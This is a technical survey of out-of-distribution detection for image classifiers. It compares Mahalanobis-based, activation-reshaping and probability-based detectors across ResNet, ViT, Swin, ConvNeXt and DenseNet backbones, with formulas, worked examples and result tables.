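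Real features have unequal variances, which makes the shell thicker. To allow for this, Müller and Hein drew random vectors from the Gaussians they had fitted to SwinV2-B's features and compared the lengths of these vectors with those of the real features. The simulated lengths varied little within each class, but the real ones varied much more, both within and between classes, and some were extreme. The features of SwinV2-B and DeiT3-B again had far more extreme values along single directions than a normal distribution would produce, while those of the augreg ViT were close to normal.

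The differences between classes are also evidence against the second assumption. For any distribution, the mean squared length of the features in a class equals the squared length of the class mean plus the total variance of the class. The fitted model has the correct means, so if a class has a larger mean squared length than the model predicts, its total variance must be larger than the shared one.

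Müller and Hein measured this mismatch directly. They rescaled the features so that the shared variance was 1 in every direction, and then compared the variance of each class with it:

$$D = \mathbb{E}_{c,u}\left[\left(u^\top \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_c\,\Sigma^{-1/2}u - 1\right)^2\right].$$

Here $\Sigma_c$ is the covariance of class $c$ alone and $u$ is a random direction. The score is 0.26 for SwinV2-B, 0.24 for DeiT3-B and 0.05 for the augreg ViT. Its square root gives the typical relative difference between a class's variance and the shared variance, which is about 50% in the first two networks and 22% in the third. With about 1,280 images per class, sampling noise would add only about 0.002 to the score, so the class variances also differ in the augreg ViT, but much less than in the other two networks.

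### An example in two dimensions

Suppose there are two classes with means $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 4)$, and the shared covariance is the identity matrix, so that the Mahalanobis distance is ordinary distance. A familiar image has the features $(8, 0)$. It points exactly in the direction of the first class but is twice as long as the mean. An unfamiliar image has the features $(1, 1)$, which are short and point halfway between the classes. Their squared distances to the nearest mean are

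$$(8-4)^2 + 0^2 = 16 \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-4)^2 + 1^2 = 10.$$

The detector rates the unfamiliar image as more familiar, and any threshold that rejects it also rejects the familiar one.

Suppose we now scale every vector to length one. If the training images of each class spread evenly around their class direction, the new means are close to $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and by symmetry the shared covariance is still a multiple of the identity. The familiar image moves to $(1, 0)$, at a distance of about 0. The unfamiliar one moves to $(0.71, 0.71)$, at a squared distance of about $0.29^2 + 0.71^2 \approx 0.59$, so the detector now correctly ranks it as farther away than the familiar image.

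SwinV2-B behaves similarly, with longer feature vectors getting larger distances for both ImageNet and NINCO images. To test whether length itself is responsible, Müller and Hein multiplied the features of the NINCO images by a constant and left the ImageNet features unchanged. The detector rejected every NINCO image when the features were twice their original length and accepted them all at about half the length. It still accepted them all when the constant was zero, which gave every NINCO image the same all-zero feature vector.

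It may seem odd that a vector of zeros looks familiar. But a typical familiar image isn't close to its class mean either. Averaged over the training images, the squared distance to the correct class mean is exactly

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i (\phi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i})^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi(x_i)-\mu_{y_i}) = \mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma) = d,$$

which is 1,024 for SwinV2-B. The detector has to accept images at roughly that distance. If even one of the 1,000 class means is closer than the threshold to the origin, the detector also accepts an all-zero vector.

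Müller and Hein found that unfamiliar images don't, in general, have shorter features than familiar ones. In the published networks they examined, NINCO images often had longer features than ImageNet images, while synthetic noise tended to have shorter ones. Earlier work had suggested that unfamiliar images usually have shorter features, which would let length serve as a detection score.

### Results with normalised features

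Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length,

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert},$$

and then computes the class means, the covariance and the distances as before. The table shows the deviation score $D$ and the FPR95 on NINCO, before and after this change. All nine networks are base-size. Eight had ImageNet-21k pretraining, and CLIP learned from captions and about 12,000 ImageNet classes.

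| Backbone | $D$ before | $D$ after | FPR95 before | FPR95 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, augreg | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3 | 35.7 |
| ViT-B/16, miil | 0.12 | 0.09 | 56.2 | 35.4 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8 | 45.9 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 57.2 | 35.8 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 0.17 | 0.11 | 48.7 | 28.8 |
| EVA-02-B | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7 | 23.8 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3 | 22.4 |
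| DeiT3-B | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5 | 38.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2 | 31.3 |

After normalisation, SwinV2-B's error rate falls by almost half, to 31.3%, below the augreg ViT's. Only augreg2, DeiT3-B and CLIP now do worse than the augreg ViT, which had seemed an unusually good backbone for OOD detection, and both convolutional networks do better. Across all 44 models, the average FPR95 on NINCO falls from 53.8% to 42.9%.

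Normalisation also spreads the false alarms more evenly across classes. When the detector rejects 5% of the familiar images, SwinV2-B's rejected images come from 634 of the 1,000 classes before normalisation and 728 after it. With 50 test images per class, random rejections would come from about 920 classes, so the shared covariance still fits some classes much better than others.

However, the deviation score is a poor guide to which backbones will fail. ConvNeXtV2-B and EVA-02-B have high scores but do well even without normalisation, while augreg2 has a fairly low score and the worst result in the table. Across the nine networks, the rank correlation between the score and FPR95 before normalisation is only 0.05. The drop in the score after normalisation is more informative, and its rank correlation with the improvement in FPR95 is about 0.6. So a better fit seems to help a given network,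 but something else must explain much of the difference between networks.

Averaged over the five OOD sets, normalisation made three of the 44 models worse. Two are the base-size and large augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k, which went from 25.7% to 28.3% and from 21.0% to 23.9% respectively. Their feature lengths vary little and don't correlate with the Mahalanobis distance, so normalisation has nothing to correct. The third is a ResNet-50 with the newer torchvision weights, which went from 49.5% to 52.0%. It improved on the near-OOD sets, from 75.5% to 65.4%, but got worse on the far-OOD sets, from 32.2% to 43.0%. In that network, feature length seems to help detect images that are very different from ImageNet.

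### Why black images look familiar

The same explanation covers many of the failed unit tests. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ConvNeXt with the Mahalanobis detector accepts every black, white and grey image. Such images contain almost no variation, so they often produce small activations and short feature vectors, which the Mahalanobis detector accepts. They also found that MSP and an angle-based score reject the same images, which fits this explanation. The angle doesn't depend on the vector's length, and a very short vector gives logits close to the final layer's bias terms, which usually don't favour any class strongly.

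The table shows how many of the 17 unit tests some of Müller and Hein's models failed.

| Backbone | Pretraining before ImageNet-1k | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 5 | 0 |
| SwinV2-B | ImageNet-21k | 10 | 0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | captions, then 12,000 classes | 14 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, miil | ImageNet-21k | 17 | 0 |
| ViT-B/16, augreg2 | ImageNet-21k | 16 | 7 |
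| SwinV2-B | none | 12 | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | none | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B | none | 14 | 15 |
| ResNet-50 | none | 0 | 1 |

Feature length can't be the whole cause, because normalisation barely helps ConvNeXt-B and DeiT3-B when they are trained on ImageNet-1k alone. The shared covariance is another plausible cause. On a ConvNeXt trained on ImageNet-1k, the angle-based score passes six of the seven unit tests for which Bitterwolf and colleagues give detailed results. Mahalanobis++ also uses only the direction of the features, yet it fails 15 of the 17 tests on ConvNeXt-B, including at least four of those six. The main difference between the two scores is that Mahalanobis++ weights each direction by the inverse of the covariance.

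### The relative Mahalanobis distance

An earlier remedy came from Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*. They fit one more Gaussian, with mean $\mu_0$ and covariance $\Sigma_0$, to all the training features without using the class labels. The relative distance to class $c$ is the ordinary squared distance minus the squared distance under this global Gaussian:

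$$r_c(x) = (\phi-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-\mu_c) - (\phi-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(\phi-\mu_0).$$

The detection score is the negative of the smallest $r_c$. Up to a constant and a factor of 2, this is a log-likelihood ratio that measures how much better the image fits one class than the training set as a whole.

The relative distance also ranks the two images in the two-dimensional example correctly. If the classes are equally large, the global Gaussian has its mean at $(2, 2)$, with a variance of 9 along the line through the two class means and 1 perpendicular to it. The familiar image at $(8, 0)$ has a global squared distance of $32/9 + 8 \approx 11.6$, so its relative distance is $16 - 11.6 = 4.4$. The unfamiliar image at $(1, 1)$ has a relative distance of $10 - 2 = 8$.

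Ren and colleagues addressed a problem other than feature length. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and split the Mahalanobis distance into the contributions of its principal directions. In the 120 directions with the largest variance, CIFAR-10 images were clearly further from the class means than CIFAR-100 images. In the remaining directions, the two sets looked alike, but each direction still adds a random amount to the total. If the features are Gaussian, 500 such directions add noise with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2 \times 500} \approx 32$, which can easily hide a real difference of 20. Subtracting the distance under the global Gaussian removes most of this noise, because the class Gaussians and the global Gaussian are nearly identical in these directions.

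These are some of their AUROCs with CIFAR-100 as ID and CIFAR-10 as OOD:

| Backbone | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, no pretraining | 74.91 | 81.01 |
| CLIP, not fine-tuned | 71.40 | 81.83 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained, not fine-tuned | 67.19 | 79.91 |
| ViT-B/16, pretrained and fine-tuned | 94.42 | 93.09 |

The relative Mahalanobis distance helps most when the network has not been fine-tuned on the familiar classes. Ren and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning removes most of the features that don't distinguish between classes, so the subtraction has little left to correct.

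On ImageNet, Bitterwolf and colleagues found the relative Mahalanobis distance more dependable than the ordinary one. It was best or close to best for most of their models, despite its failures on the unit tests. Normalisation helps more. For SwinV2-B on NINCO, the relative distance lowers FPR95 from 58.2% to 48.2%, while normalisation lowers it to 31.3%. Combining the two gives 34.4%. Averaged over Müller and Hein's 44 models and all five OOD sets, FPR95 is 42.5% for the ordinary distance, 41.8% for the relative distance, 34.9% for the normalised distance and 38.9% for the combination. On NINCO alone, the combination (43.2%) is about as good as normalisation (42.9%).

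### Is length one the best choice?

*A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* treats normalisation as a matter of degree. It divides each feature vector by a power of its length,

$$\phi_\beta(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^{\beta}},$$

so the new length is $\lVert\phi(x)\rVert^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, and $\beta = 1$ gives Mahalanobis++. With $\beta = 0.5$, vectors of length 4 and 16 shrink to lengths 2 and 4, which reduces the difference between them without removing it. A negative $\beta$ exaggerates the difference. The best value varied widely between models and between OOD sets, and was sometimes negative.

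This study found a much smaller benefit from full normalisation, which lowered the average FPR95 over 12 transformers only from 37.2% to 36.0%. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference, because they include no SwinV2 or convolutional network but do include two ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21k that full normalisation made worse. Their FPR95 rose from 35.7% to 38.7% at base size and from 25.3% to 28.2% at large size. Müller and Hein had found a similar effect for the augreg ViTs. A CLIP model improved from 33.5% to 27.8%.

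A user has to choose $\beta$ without seeing any OOD images. The proposed rule uses the number of directions in which neighbouring familiar images differ in feature space, and how steeply the variance within classes falls from the largest principal direction to the smallest. It picks the $\beta$ at which the product of these two quantities has its clearest peak or dip. This lowered the average FPR95 to 35.3%, 0.7 points lower than with full normalisation, and avoided the damage to the two ViTs.

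The theory behind the rule isn't very tidy. Across unmodified models, a lower product goes with better detection. Within a single model, though, the best $\beta$ is usually near the product's maximum, but for some ViTs it is near the minimum. The study acknowledges that the relationship across models need not determine the one within a model.

Its analysis does help to explain why normalisation isn't always enough. Let $\delta$ be the difference between an image's features and a class mean, and $p_i$ the share of $\lVert\delta\rVert^2$ that lies along principal direction $i$. The squared Mahalanobis distance is then exactly

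$$\lVert\delta\rVert^2 \sum_i \frac{p_i}{\lambda_i}.$$

The Mahalanobis distance depends on the size and direction of the difference between an image's features and a class mean. Normalising the features mainly limits the effect of size. The effect of direction can still vary greatly if the features have very small variances in some directions, because the detector divides by those variances.

Those small-variance directions were noise in Ren's Wide ResNet, but they can be useful in other backbones. For a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21k and not fine-tuned, the same study got the lowest FPR95 mainly from the directions with the smallest variance. Discarding them might therefore improve detection on one backbone and worsen it on another.

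*Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* adjusts the covariance matrix and reports better near-OOD detection with a ResNet-18 for both the ordinary and the relative Mahalanobis distance. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (2026) normalises the features and adds a small constant to the diagonal of the covariance matrix, because the inverse of the matrix becomes unstable if one direction has most of the variance.

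In *MahaVar*, Kim and Yoon (2026) extend the Mahalanobis++ score with the variance of an image's distances to all the class means. A familiar image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, so this variance is high. An unfamiliar image tends to be far from all of them, so its distances vary less. The extended score gave the best average results among the methods they tested on ResNet-50, Swin-B and ViT-B.

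Their theory predicts a weaker effect for ViT-B. It assumes that all class means are equally far apart, and 1,000 means can be equally far apart only in a space of at least 999 dimensions. ViT-B has only 768 features, compared with 2,048 for ResNet-50 and 1,024 for Swin-B. Kim and Yoon did find weaker separation between familiar and unfamiliar images in ViT-B.

### What makes feature lengths vary?

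The type of backbone can't be the main cause. Müller and Hein compared the feature lengths of four ViT-B/16 models with the same architecture, and only the augreg version had stable lengths. The number of features doesn't explain it either, since all four have 768.

Fine-tuning alone can make a large difference. The augreg and augreg2 versions differ only in their fine-tuning, but augreg2's lengths vary much more and its deviation score is almost three times as high. Because both the learning rate and the augmentation changed, it's unclear which of them matters.

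The training loss also affects how well the detector works. One ResNet-50 in the 44-model study was trained with a supervised contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together and pushes other images away. This loss normalises the features before comparing them, so it puts no direct constraint on their length. With the ordinary Mahalanobis detector, this network had an FPR95 of 98.3% on NINCO, compared with 69.9% for the ResNet-50 trained with the usual classification loss. It also failed all 17 unit tests. Normalising the features lowered its FPR95 to 59.6%, and it then passed every test.

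In a ViT, the final LayerNorm limits what can make feature vectors differ in length. It first rescales the 768 entries of the class token to mean 0 and variance 1, which gives every image a vector of length $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$. It then multiplies each entry by a learned scale and adds a learned shift. Only this second step can make the lengths differ, and it produces a long vector when the large entries fall where the learned scales are large. Because LayerNorm removes the overall size of the activations, small activations can't directly explain why a ViT gives black images short feature vectors. Comparing the learned scales of augreg and augreg2 would be an easy way to look for the cause, but Müller and Hein don't report them or explain why the augreg recipe produces such regular features.

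## Why do detectors designed on ReLU convolutional networks often fail on other backbones?

ASH, a method that removes an image's small feature activations and enlarges the rest, is one of the best detectors on the original ResNet-50. But across the 44 ImageNet models that Müller and Hein tested, its average FPR95 was 90.7%, close to the 95% that random guessing would give. It did worse than guessing on 25 of them. Rozumnyi and colleagues also found that methods that reshape activations or weights were the weakest group among their 21 detectors.

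Researchers developed the well-known detectors ASH, ReAct and GradNorm mainly on convolutional networks with ReLU. The standard benchmark, OpenOOD, encouraged this because its first version used only ResNet-50 for ImageNet. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) added ViT and Swin.

### How ReAct, ASH and GradNorm work

ReAct and ASH edit the feature vector, pass it through the final linear layer and compute the energy score from the new logits. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) treats both methods as replacements for the ordinary ReLU.

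ReAct clips large features. It sets a threshold $b$ at a high percentile of the features of familiar training images, and then replaces every larger value in a new image with $b$:

$$\tilde\phi_i = \min(\phi_i, b).$$

The reason is that unfamiliar images often produce a few abnormally large features in a ResNet-50, and these can inflate the logits.

ASH needs no training images. It takes a percentile of the image's own features and sets everything below it to zero. One version, ASH-P, leaves the remaining features alone, and another, ASH-B, gives them all the same value. The most successful version, ASH-S, multiplies them by $e^r$, where

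$$r = \frac{Q}{Q_p}, \qquad Q = \sum_i \phi_i, \qquad Q_p = \text{the sum of the features that remain}.$$

A later method, SCALE, multiplies all the features by $e^r$ and prunes none. Djurisic, Liu and Nikolic (2024), in *Logit Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, recall that networks still classified well even after ASH pruned up to 90% of the features.

To illustrate the effect, suppose a model has eight non-negative features and its top logit is their sum. ReAct clips the features at 3, and ASH-S keeps the two largest.

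| | Familiar image | Unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 8, 3, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| Top logit | 12 | 13 |
| Top logit after ReAct | 12 | 8 |
| $r$ | 12/6 = 2 | 13/11 ≈ 1.18 |
| Top logit after ASH-S | 44.3 | 35.9 |

One large feature initially gives the unfamiliar image the higher logit. Both methods reverse this order. ASH-S does so because the familiar image's total is spread over more features, which makes its $r$ larger.

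GradNorm uses the gradient of a loss that would push the predicted probabilities towards a uniform distribution. For the weight that connects feature $i$ to class $k$, this gradient is $(p_k - 1/K)\,\phi_i$, where $K$ is the number of classes. Adding up the absolute values over the whole final layer gives

$$s_{\text{GradNorm}}(x) = \Big(\sum_i |\phi_i|\Big)\Big(\sum_k \big|p_k - \tfrac{1}{K}\big|\Big).$$

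GradNorm multiplies the total size of the features by a measure of the network's confidence. With 1,000 classes, this measure ranges from 0, when every class has the same probability, to 1.998, when one class has all of it. Because the score also grows with feature size, GradNorm works best on networks where familiar images produce larger features than unfamiliar ones.

### What changes when features can be negative

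ResNet and DenseNet features are never negative, whereas ViT, Swin, ConvNeXt and MLP-Mixer have both positive and negative features. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guglielmo and Masana, 2026) lists ten highly accurate ImageNet models, only two of which, a RegNet and a ResNet-152, have purely non-negative features.

One problem negative features cause for ASH is that pruning removes useful information. In a ReLU network, the lowest features are close to zero and contribute little to any logit. In a ViT, the lowest features are the most strongly negative ones. For example, an image might have the features (3, 3, 1, 0, −1, −1, −2, −2), and a class might have weights of 1 for the first two features, −1 for the last three and 0 for the rest. The logit is 11, and the negative features contribute 5 of that. Keeping only the two largest features reduces the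 logit to 6.

The second problem is the ratio $r$. It is at least 1 when all features are non-negative, because $Q$ is then at least $Q_p$, but mixed signs make positive and negative features cancel in $Q$, so $r$ can fall below 1. The image above has $Q = 1$ and $Q_p = 6$, so its features grow by a factor of only $e^{1/6} \approx 1.18$. An image with weaker features, (2, 2, 1, 0, 0, −1, −1, −1), has $Q = 2$ and $Q_p = 4$, and its features grow by a factor of 1.65.

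The final LayerNorm in a ViT nearly guarantees this cancellation. Before applying its learned scale and shift, it makes $Q$ exactly zero for every image, so $Q$ is a poor measure of how strongly the network responded.

Guglielmo and Masana measured how much this matters on ImageNet. The table gives AUROCs averaged over NINCO, SSB-hard, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O. EfficientNet-B0 is a convolutional network whose activation function, SiLU, can output slightly negative values.

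| Score | ResNet-50 | EfficientNet-B0 | ConvNeXt-B | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 84.03 | 76.76 | 59.36 | 72.35 |
| ReAct | 87.15 | 84.27 | 80.85 | 79.12 |
| ASH-P | 85.44 | 63.24 | 16.89 | 22.32 |
| ASH-B | 88.75 | 47.50 | 65.33 | 52.57 |
| ASH-S | 89.68 | 56.18 | 26.86 | 22.68 |
| SCALE | 90.42 | 59.05 | 65.22 | 68.64 |

All three versions of ASH improve the energy score on ResNet-50 but worsen it on EfficientNet and ViT. Guglielmo and Masana tuned the settings on held-out OOD images, so poor settings don't explain the drop. Because EfficientNet is convolutional, its drop suggests that the sign of the features matters more here than whether the network uses attention.

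Some of these results are far below chance, which means the scores still help separate in-distribution from OOD images but rank them in the wrong order. Reversing the ASH-P score on ConvNeXt-B would give an AUROC of 83.11%. However, a user would need OOD images to discover that the score should be reversed, and the reversed score would fail on a ResNet.

The ReLU explanation fits ASH well but not ReAct. ReAct improves the energy score on all four networks, by 21 points on ConvNeXt-B, because clipping unusually large values doesn't require the other values to be non-negative.

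Djurisic and colleagues' method, LTS, multiplies the logits by the square of a ratio like $r$. On ViT, Swin and MLP-Mixer, they first apply a ReLU to the features. They report that this improves detection, but a difference between backbones remains. When they combined LTS with ReAct, FPR95 averaged 19.74% on ResNet-50, 57.59% on ViT-B/16 and 61.97% on a small Swin, over iNaturalist, Textures and two scene datasets.

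### GradNorm and GEN on Swin

*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) tested a ViT-B/16 and a small Swin on the same five datasets as Guglielmo and Masana. On Swin, ASH had an AUROC of 45.26% and GradNorm 40.49%, both below the 50% expected by chance. On the ViT, ASH had 52.22% and GradNorm 46.52%.

GradNorm's confidence factor is probably not at fault, because MSP, which uses the same probabilities, reached 84.47% on that Swin. The problem is more likely to be GradNorm's other factor, the sum of the features' absolute values. LayerNorm may make this sum lower for familiar images instead of higher. It fixes the sum of the squared features, so the sum of absolute values is smaller when a few features stand out. For example, (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) both have a mean of 0 and the same sum of squares, but their absolute values add up to 4 and 3.46. If familiar images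 make a few features stand out, GradNorm would give them lower scores. Oh and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

GEN, short for generalised entropy, reached 86.19% on Swin and 85.33% on the ViT. It uses only the $M$ largest probabilities:

$$s_{\text{GEN}}(x) = -\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_{(m)}^{\gamma}\,(1-p_{(m)})^{\gamma}.$$

The exponent $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1, and a small value makes the score sensitive to low-probability classes. With $\gamma = 0.1$, a class with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.87 to the sum, and one with a probability of 0.001 still contributes 0.50. GEN can therefore distinguish between two images with the same top probability if one of them leaves more probability on the next most likely classes.

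GEN doesn't use the features directly, so the sign and size of the features affect it only through the probabilities. On Müller and Hein's 44 models, its average FPR95 was 43.6%, compared with 52.7% for MSP, and it beat MSP on every model. Its FPR95 still varied between backbones, from 20.3% on EVA-02-L to 67.7% on MLP-Mixer.

### Three ResNet-50s with different training

ReAct and ASH should work on any ResNet-50 with ReLU if non-negative features were enough for them to work. The next table compares three such networks by average FPR95. The first row comes from Guglielmo and Masana and the other two from Müller and Hein, who used the same five OOD sets.

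| ResNet-50 training | Accuracy | Energy alone | ReAct | ASH-S | GEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 76.2 | 50.5 | 42.5 | 35.1 | 47.5 |
| Supervised contrastive loss | 78.7 | 47.3 | 42.1 | 40.6 | 53.5 |
| Newer torchvision recipe | 80.9 | 95.9 | 99.4 | 80.3 | 65.4 |

With the newer training recipe, ReAct accepts nearly every unfamiliar image. The architecture and activation function are the same in all three rows, so they can't be the whole cause. ReAct and ASH both end with the energy score, which is itself worse than guessing on the newer weights. Xiong and colleagues traced this to label smoothing and mixup, and largely fixed it by refitting the final layer.

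ReAct's results on the 44 models are almost the opposite of what the ReLU explanation predicts. It lowered the energy score's FPR95 on 32 of them, including all eight ConvNeXts, all four Swins and all three EfficientNets. It raised FPR95 most on the ResNet-101 and ResNet-152, from about 82% to more than 99%.

Negative features make ASH risky, but the training recipe can matter as much. ASH's second-best result among the 44 models, after the contrastive ResNet-50, was on a transformer, the original ViT-L/16 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. With ASH-S, the ViT had an FPR95 of 49.3%, far better than the ResNet-152's 80.0%.

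Even with ordinary training, the patterns that these methods exploit don't appear in every ReLU network. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each image's features by size and compared the averages at each rank. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the largest features were higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, as ReAct assumes, but in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 they were lower. Accordingly, ReAct raised the AUROC by 3.1 points on the ResNet-50 and lowered it by 0.7 on the ResNet-18.

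SCALE's theory has a similar gap. It assumes that the mean of the features divided by their standard deviation is higher for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This assumption failed in three of the four standard OpenOOD set-ups, even though all four use ReLU networks.

### DenseNet's results

DenseNet was a standard test model for these methods on small images. Djurisic and colleagues follow earlier papers in using a DenseNet-101 for both CIFAR datasets. These are its FPR95s, averaged over six OOD sets:

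| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 48.73 | 80.13 |
| Energy | 26.55 | 68.45 |
| ReAct | 26.45 | 62.27 |
| ASH-S | 15.05 | 41.40 |
| SCALE | 12.57 | 38.99 |
| LTS | 12.13 | 37.55 |

Rescaling generally improved detection by a large margin on DenseNet, but Guglielmo and Masana found that ASH-S raised FPR95 from 48.24% to 77.47% on a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The two studies share only three of their six OOD sets, so part of the contrast may come from the test images. The gains on DenseNet weren't uniform either. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, ASH-S lowered AUROC on Places365 scenes from 91.64% to 88.34%.

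Among the results from De la Jara and colleagues selected earlier, DenseNet-121 had the lowest AUROCs on ImageNet. *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) trained the same DenseNet-121 from scratch five times and shows how much such results can vary by chance. With MSP, the AUROC on iNaturalist ranged only from 86.19% to 87.28%. With another detector, two of the runs had FPR95s of 34.70% and 50.07% on the same set of scenes. Results from a single checkpoint can therefore be misleading for one detector even if they are reliable for another.

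DenseNet did much better in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Plankton Recognition* (2025), which used underwater photographs from Daya Bay in China. Han, He and colleagues trained four ResNets, three DenseNets, an SE-ResNeXt and a ViT from scratch on 54 classes, three times each. The near-OOD images showed 26 other kinds of plankton, and the far-OOD images showed bubbles and particles or came from ordinary photograph datasets. They ran 22 detectors and reported each detector's results with its best backbone.

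A DenseNet was the best backbone for 15 of the 22 detectors on near-OOD images and for 11 on far-OOD images. The table shows the near-OOD results for some of the detectors. ViM, the best detector overall, combines the logits with the part of the feature vector that lies outside the main directions of the training features.

| Detector | Best backbone | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| ViM | DenseNet-169 | 96.26 |
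| GEN | DenseNet-121 | 95.33 |
| KNN | ResNet-50 | 94.85 |
| Energy | DenseNet-121 | 94.73 |
| MSP | DenseNet-121 | 94.41 |
| ReAct | ResNet-18 | 93.72 |
| ASH | DenseNet-121 | 91.86 |
| GradNorm | ViT | 81.05 |

ASH did best with DenseNets on both near-OOD and far-OOD images, as we would expect from a method designed for non-negative features. But even with DenseNets, it did worse than the plain energy score on near-OOD images. ReAct's best result was also lower than the energy score's.

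Some detectors did best on the same family of backbones for both near-OOD and far-OOD images. ViM, the Mahalanobis detector and MSP did best on a DenseNet in both tests, and KNN did best on a ResNet, ResNet-50 for near-OOD images and ResNet-152 for far-OOD images. Energy and max logit did best on DenseNet-121 for near-OOD images but on the ViT for far-OOD images. These results don't show how far behind the other backbones were, so a detector whose best backbone changed may still work about equally well on several of them.

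GradNorm did best on the ViT in both tests, which contradicts a simple rule that it needs ReLU features. Han and colleagues gave every network 2,048 features, whereas a ViT usually has 768, so their ViT's feature sizes may behave differently. Their ViT was also trained from scratch and reached only 90.49% accuracy, against 96.15% for DenseNet-121, 95.42% for ResNet-18 and 94.92% for ResNet-50. DenseNet's lead over the ViT here is therefore weak evidence about pretrained transformers.

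### Detectors based on the order of the features

Guglielmo and Masana's own method, Ranked Activation Shift (RAS), keeps the order of an image's features and discards their sizes:

1. Sort the features of each familiar image by size, and average the values at each rank to get a reference profile.
2. In a new image, replace the largest feature with the largest value in the profile, the second largest with the second, and so on.
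3. Compute the logits and the energy score from the new features.

If the profile is (4, 2, 1), the features (1, 9, −2) become (2, 4, 1). The method works the same way for features of either sign and needs no tuning. It also hardly affects classification accuracy, which stayed at 81.14% for ViT-B/16 and fell from 76.17% to 76.04% for ResNet-50.

RAS transfers to other backbones much better than ASH. Its AUROC was 86.55% on ResNet-50, 83.78% on EfficientNet-B0, 84.86% on ConvNeXt-B and 81.48% on ViT-B/16, a range of 5 points compared with 67 for ASH-S. However, RAS scored lower than SCALE on the original ResNet-50, where SCALE reached 90.42%.

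The improvement comes from both reducing large features and raising small ones, whereas ReAct's reasoning would suggest that only the reduction helps. On ImageNet, lowering features above the profile increased the energy score's AUROC by 2.01 points, raising those below it increased it by 2.17, and doing both increased it by 2.86. Guglielmo and Masana attribute most of the gain to smaller variation in the scores. For example, the standard deviation of the energy score among familiar ImageNet images fell from 4.38 to 3.12.

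RAS performs consistently across backbones, but it isn't the best choice on every one. On what appears to be the same ViT-B/16, Oh and colleagues got 85.33% with GEN and 87.18% with the Mahalanobis detector, both well above RAS with the energy score. RAS can also be used to prepare features for the Mahalanobis detector. Using it instead of dividing the features by their length lowered the average FPR95 from 24.3% to 22.1% on a ConvNeXt-B and from 38.9% to 37.6% on a Swin.

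### Why Swin suits a sparse-feature detector less well

Oh and colleagues designed their detector for transformers from the start. They train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses the ViT's 768 features as 7,680 new ones and keeps at most the 128 largest active for each image. For each class, they average these new features over the training images and identify the strongest. To score an image, they compare how its total activation is distributed across the strongest features of its predicted class with the same distribution for the class average.

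Unfamiliar images usually activate the features of the class they resemble, but less strongly and more evenly than familiar images, whose activations peak sharply in a few features. The detector measures this difference in the shape of the activations.

| | Near-OOD FPR95, ViT | Near-OOD FPR95, Swin | Far-OOD FPR95, ViT | Far-OOD FPR95, Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-feature detector | 65.23 | 68.51 | 24.77 | 26.97 |
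| Relative Mahalanobis | 65.38 | 66.28 | 28.75 | 29.33 |
| GEN | 70.78 | 63.72 | 32.23 | 32.76 |

The sparse-feature detector does 2 to 3 points worse on Swin. Oh and colleagues attribute this to Swin's attention within small windows and its stage-by-stage merging of tokens, which they say make its features less globally consistent and their peaks less sharp. They point out that DINOv2, whose features describe whole objects, produces sharper peaks and better detection.

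GEN does 7 points better on Swin than on the ViT for near-OOD images, which supports the view that detectors fail when they don't match the backbone's features. It is less certain whether Swin's windowed attention explains the difference, because the two networks also differ in size and training, and no experiment changed only the attention.

### Do intermediate layers help?

Another way to depend less on the final features is to use earlier layers. In *Mysteries of the Deep*, Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2025) found that a single earlier layer is rarely better than the last one in CLIP, supervised ViTs and several other kinds of pretrained model. Guglielmo and Masana found much the same when they applied RAS to each layer of their ResNets. Only the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 improved noticeably.

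Averaging the scores of several layers helped CLIP but barely changed the supervised ViTs. The detection score was CLIP's top probability over the class names, without fine-tuning. Adding well-chosen earlier layers lowered the average FPR95 from 42.27% to 30.70% for CLIP's ViT-B/16 and from 45.61% to 29.01% for its ViT-B/32. However, the ViT-B/16 got worse on one set of scenes, where its FPR95 rose from 37.41% to 45.58%.

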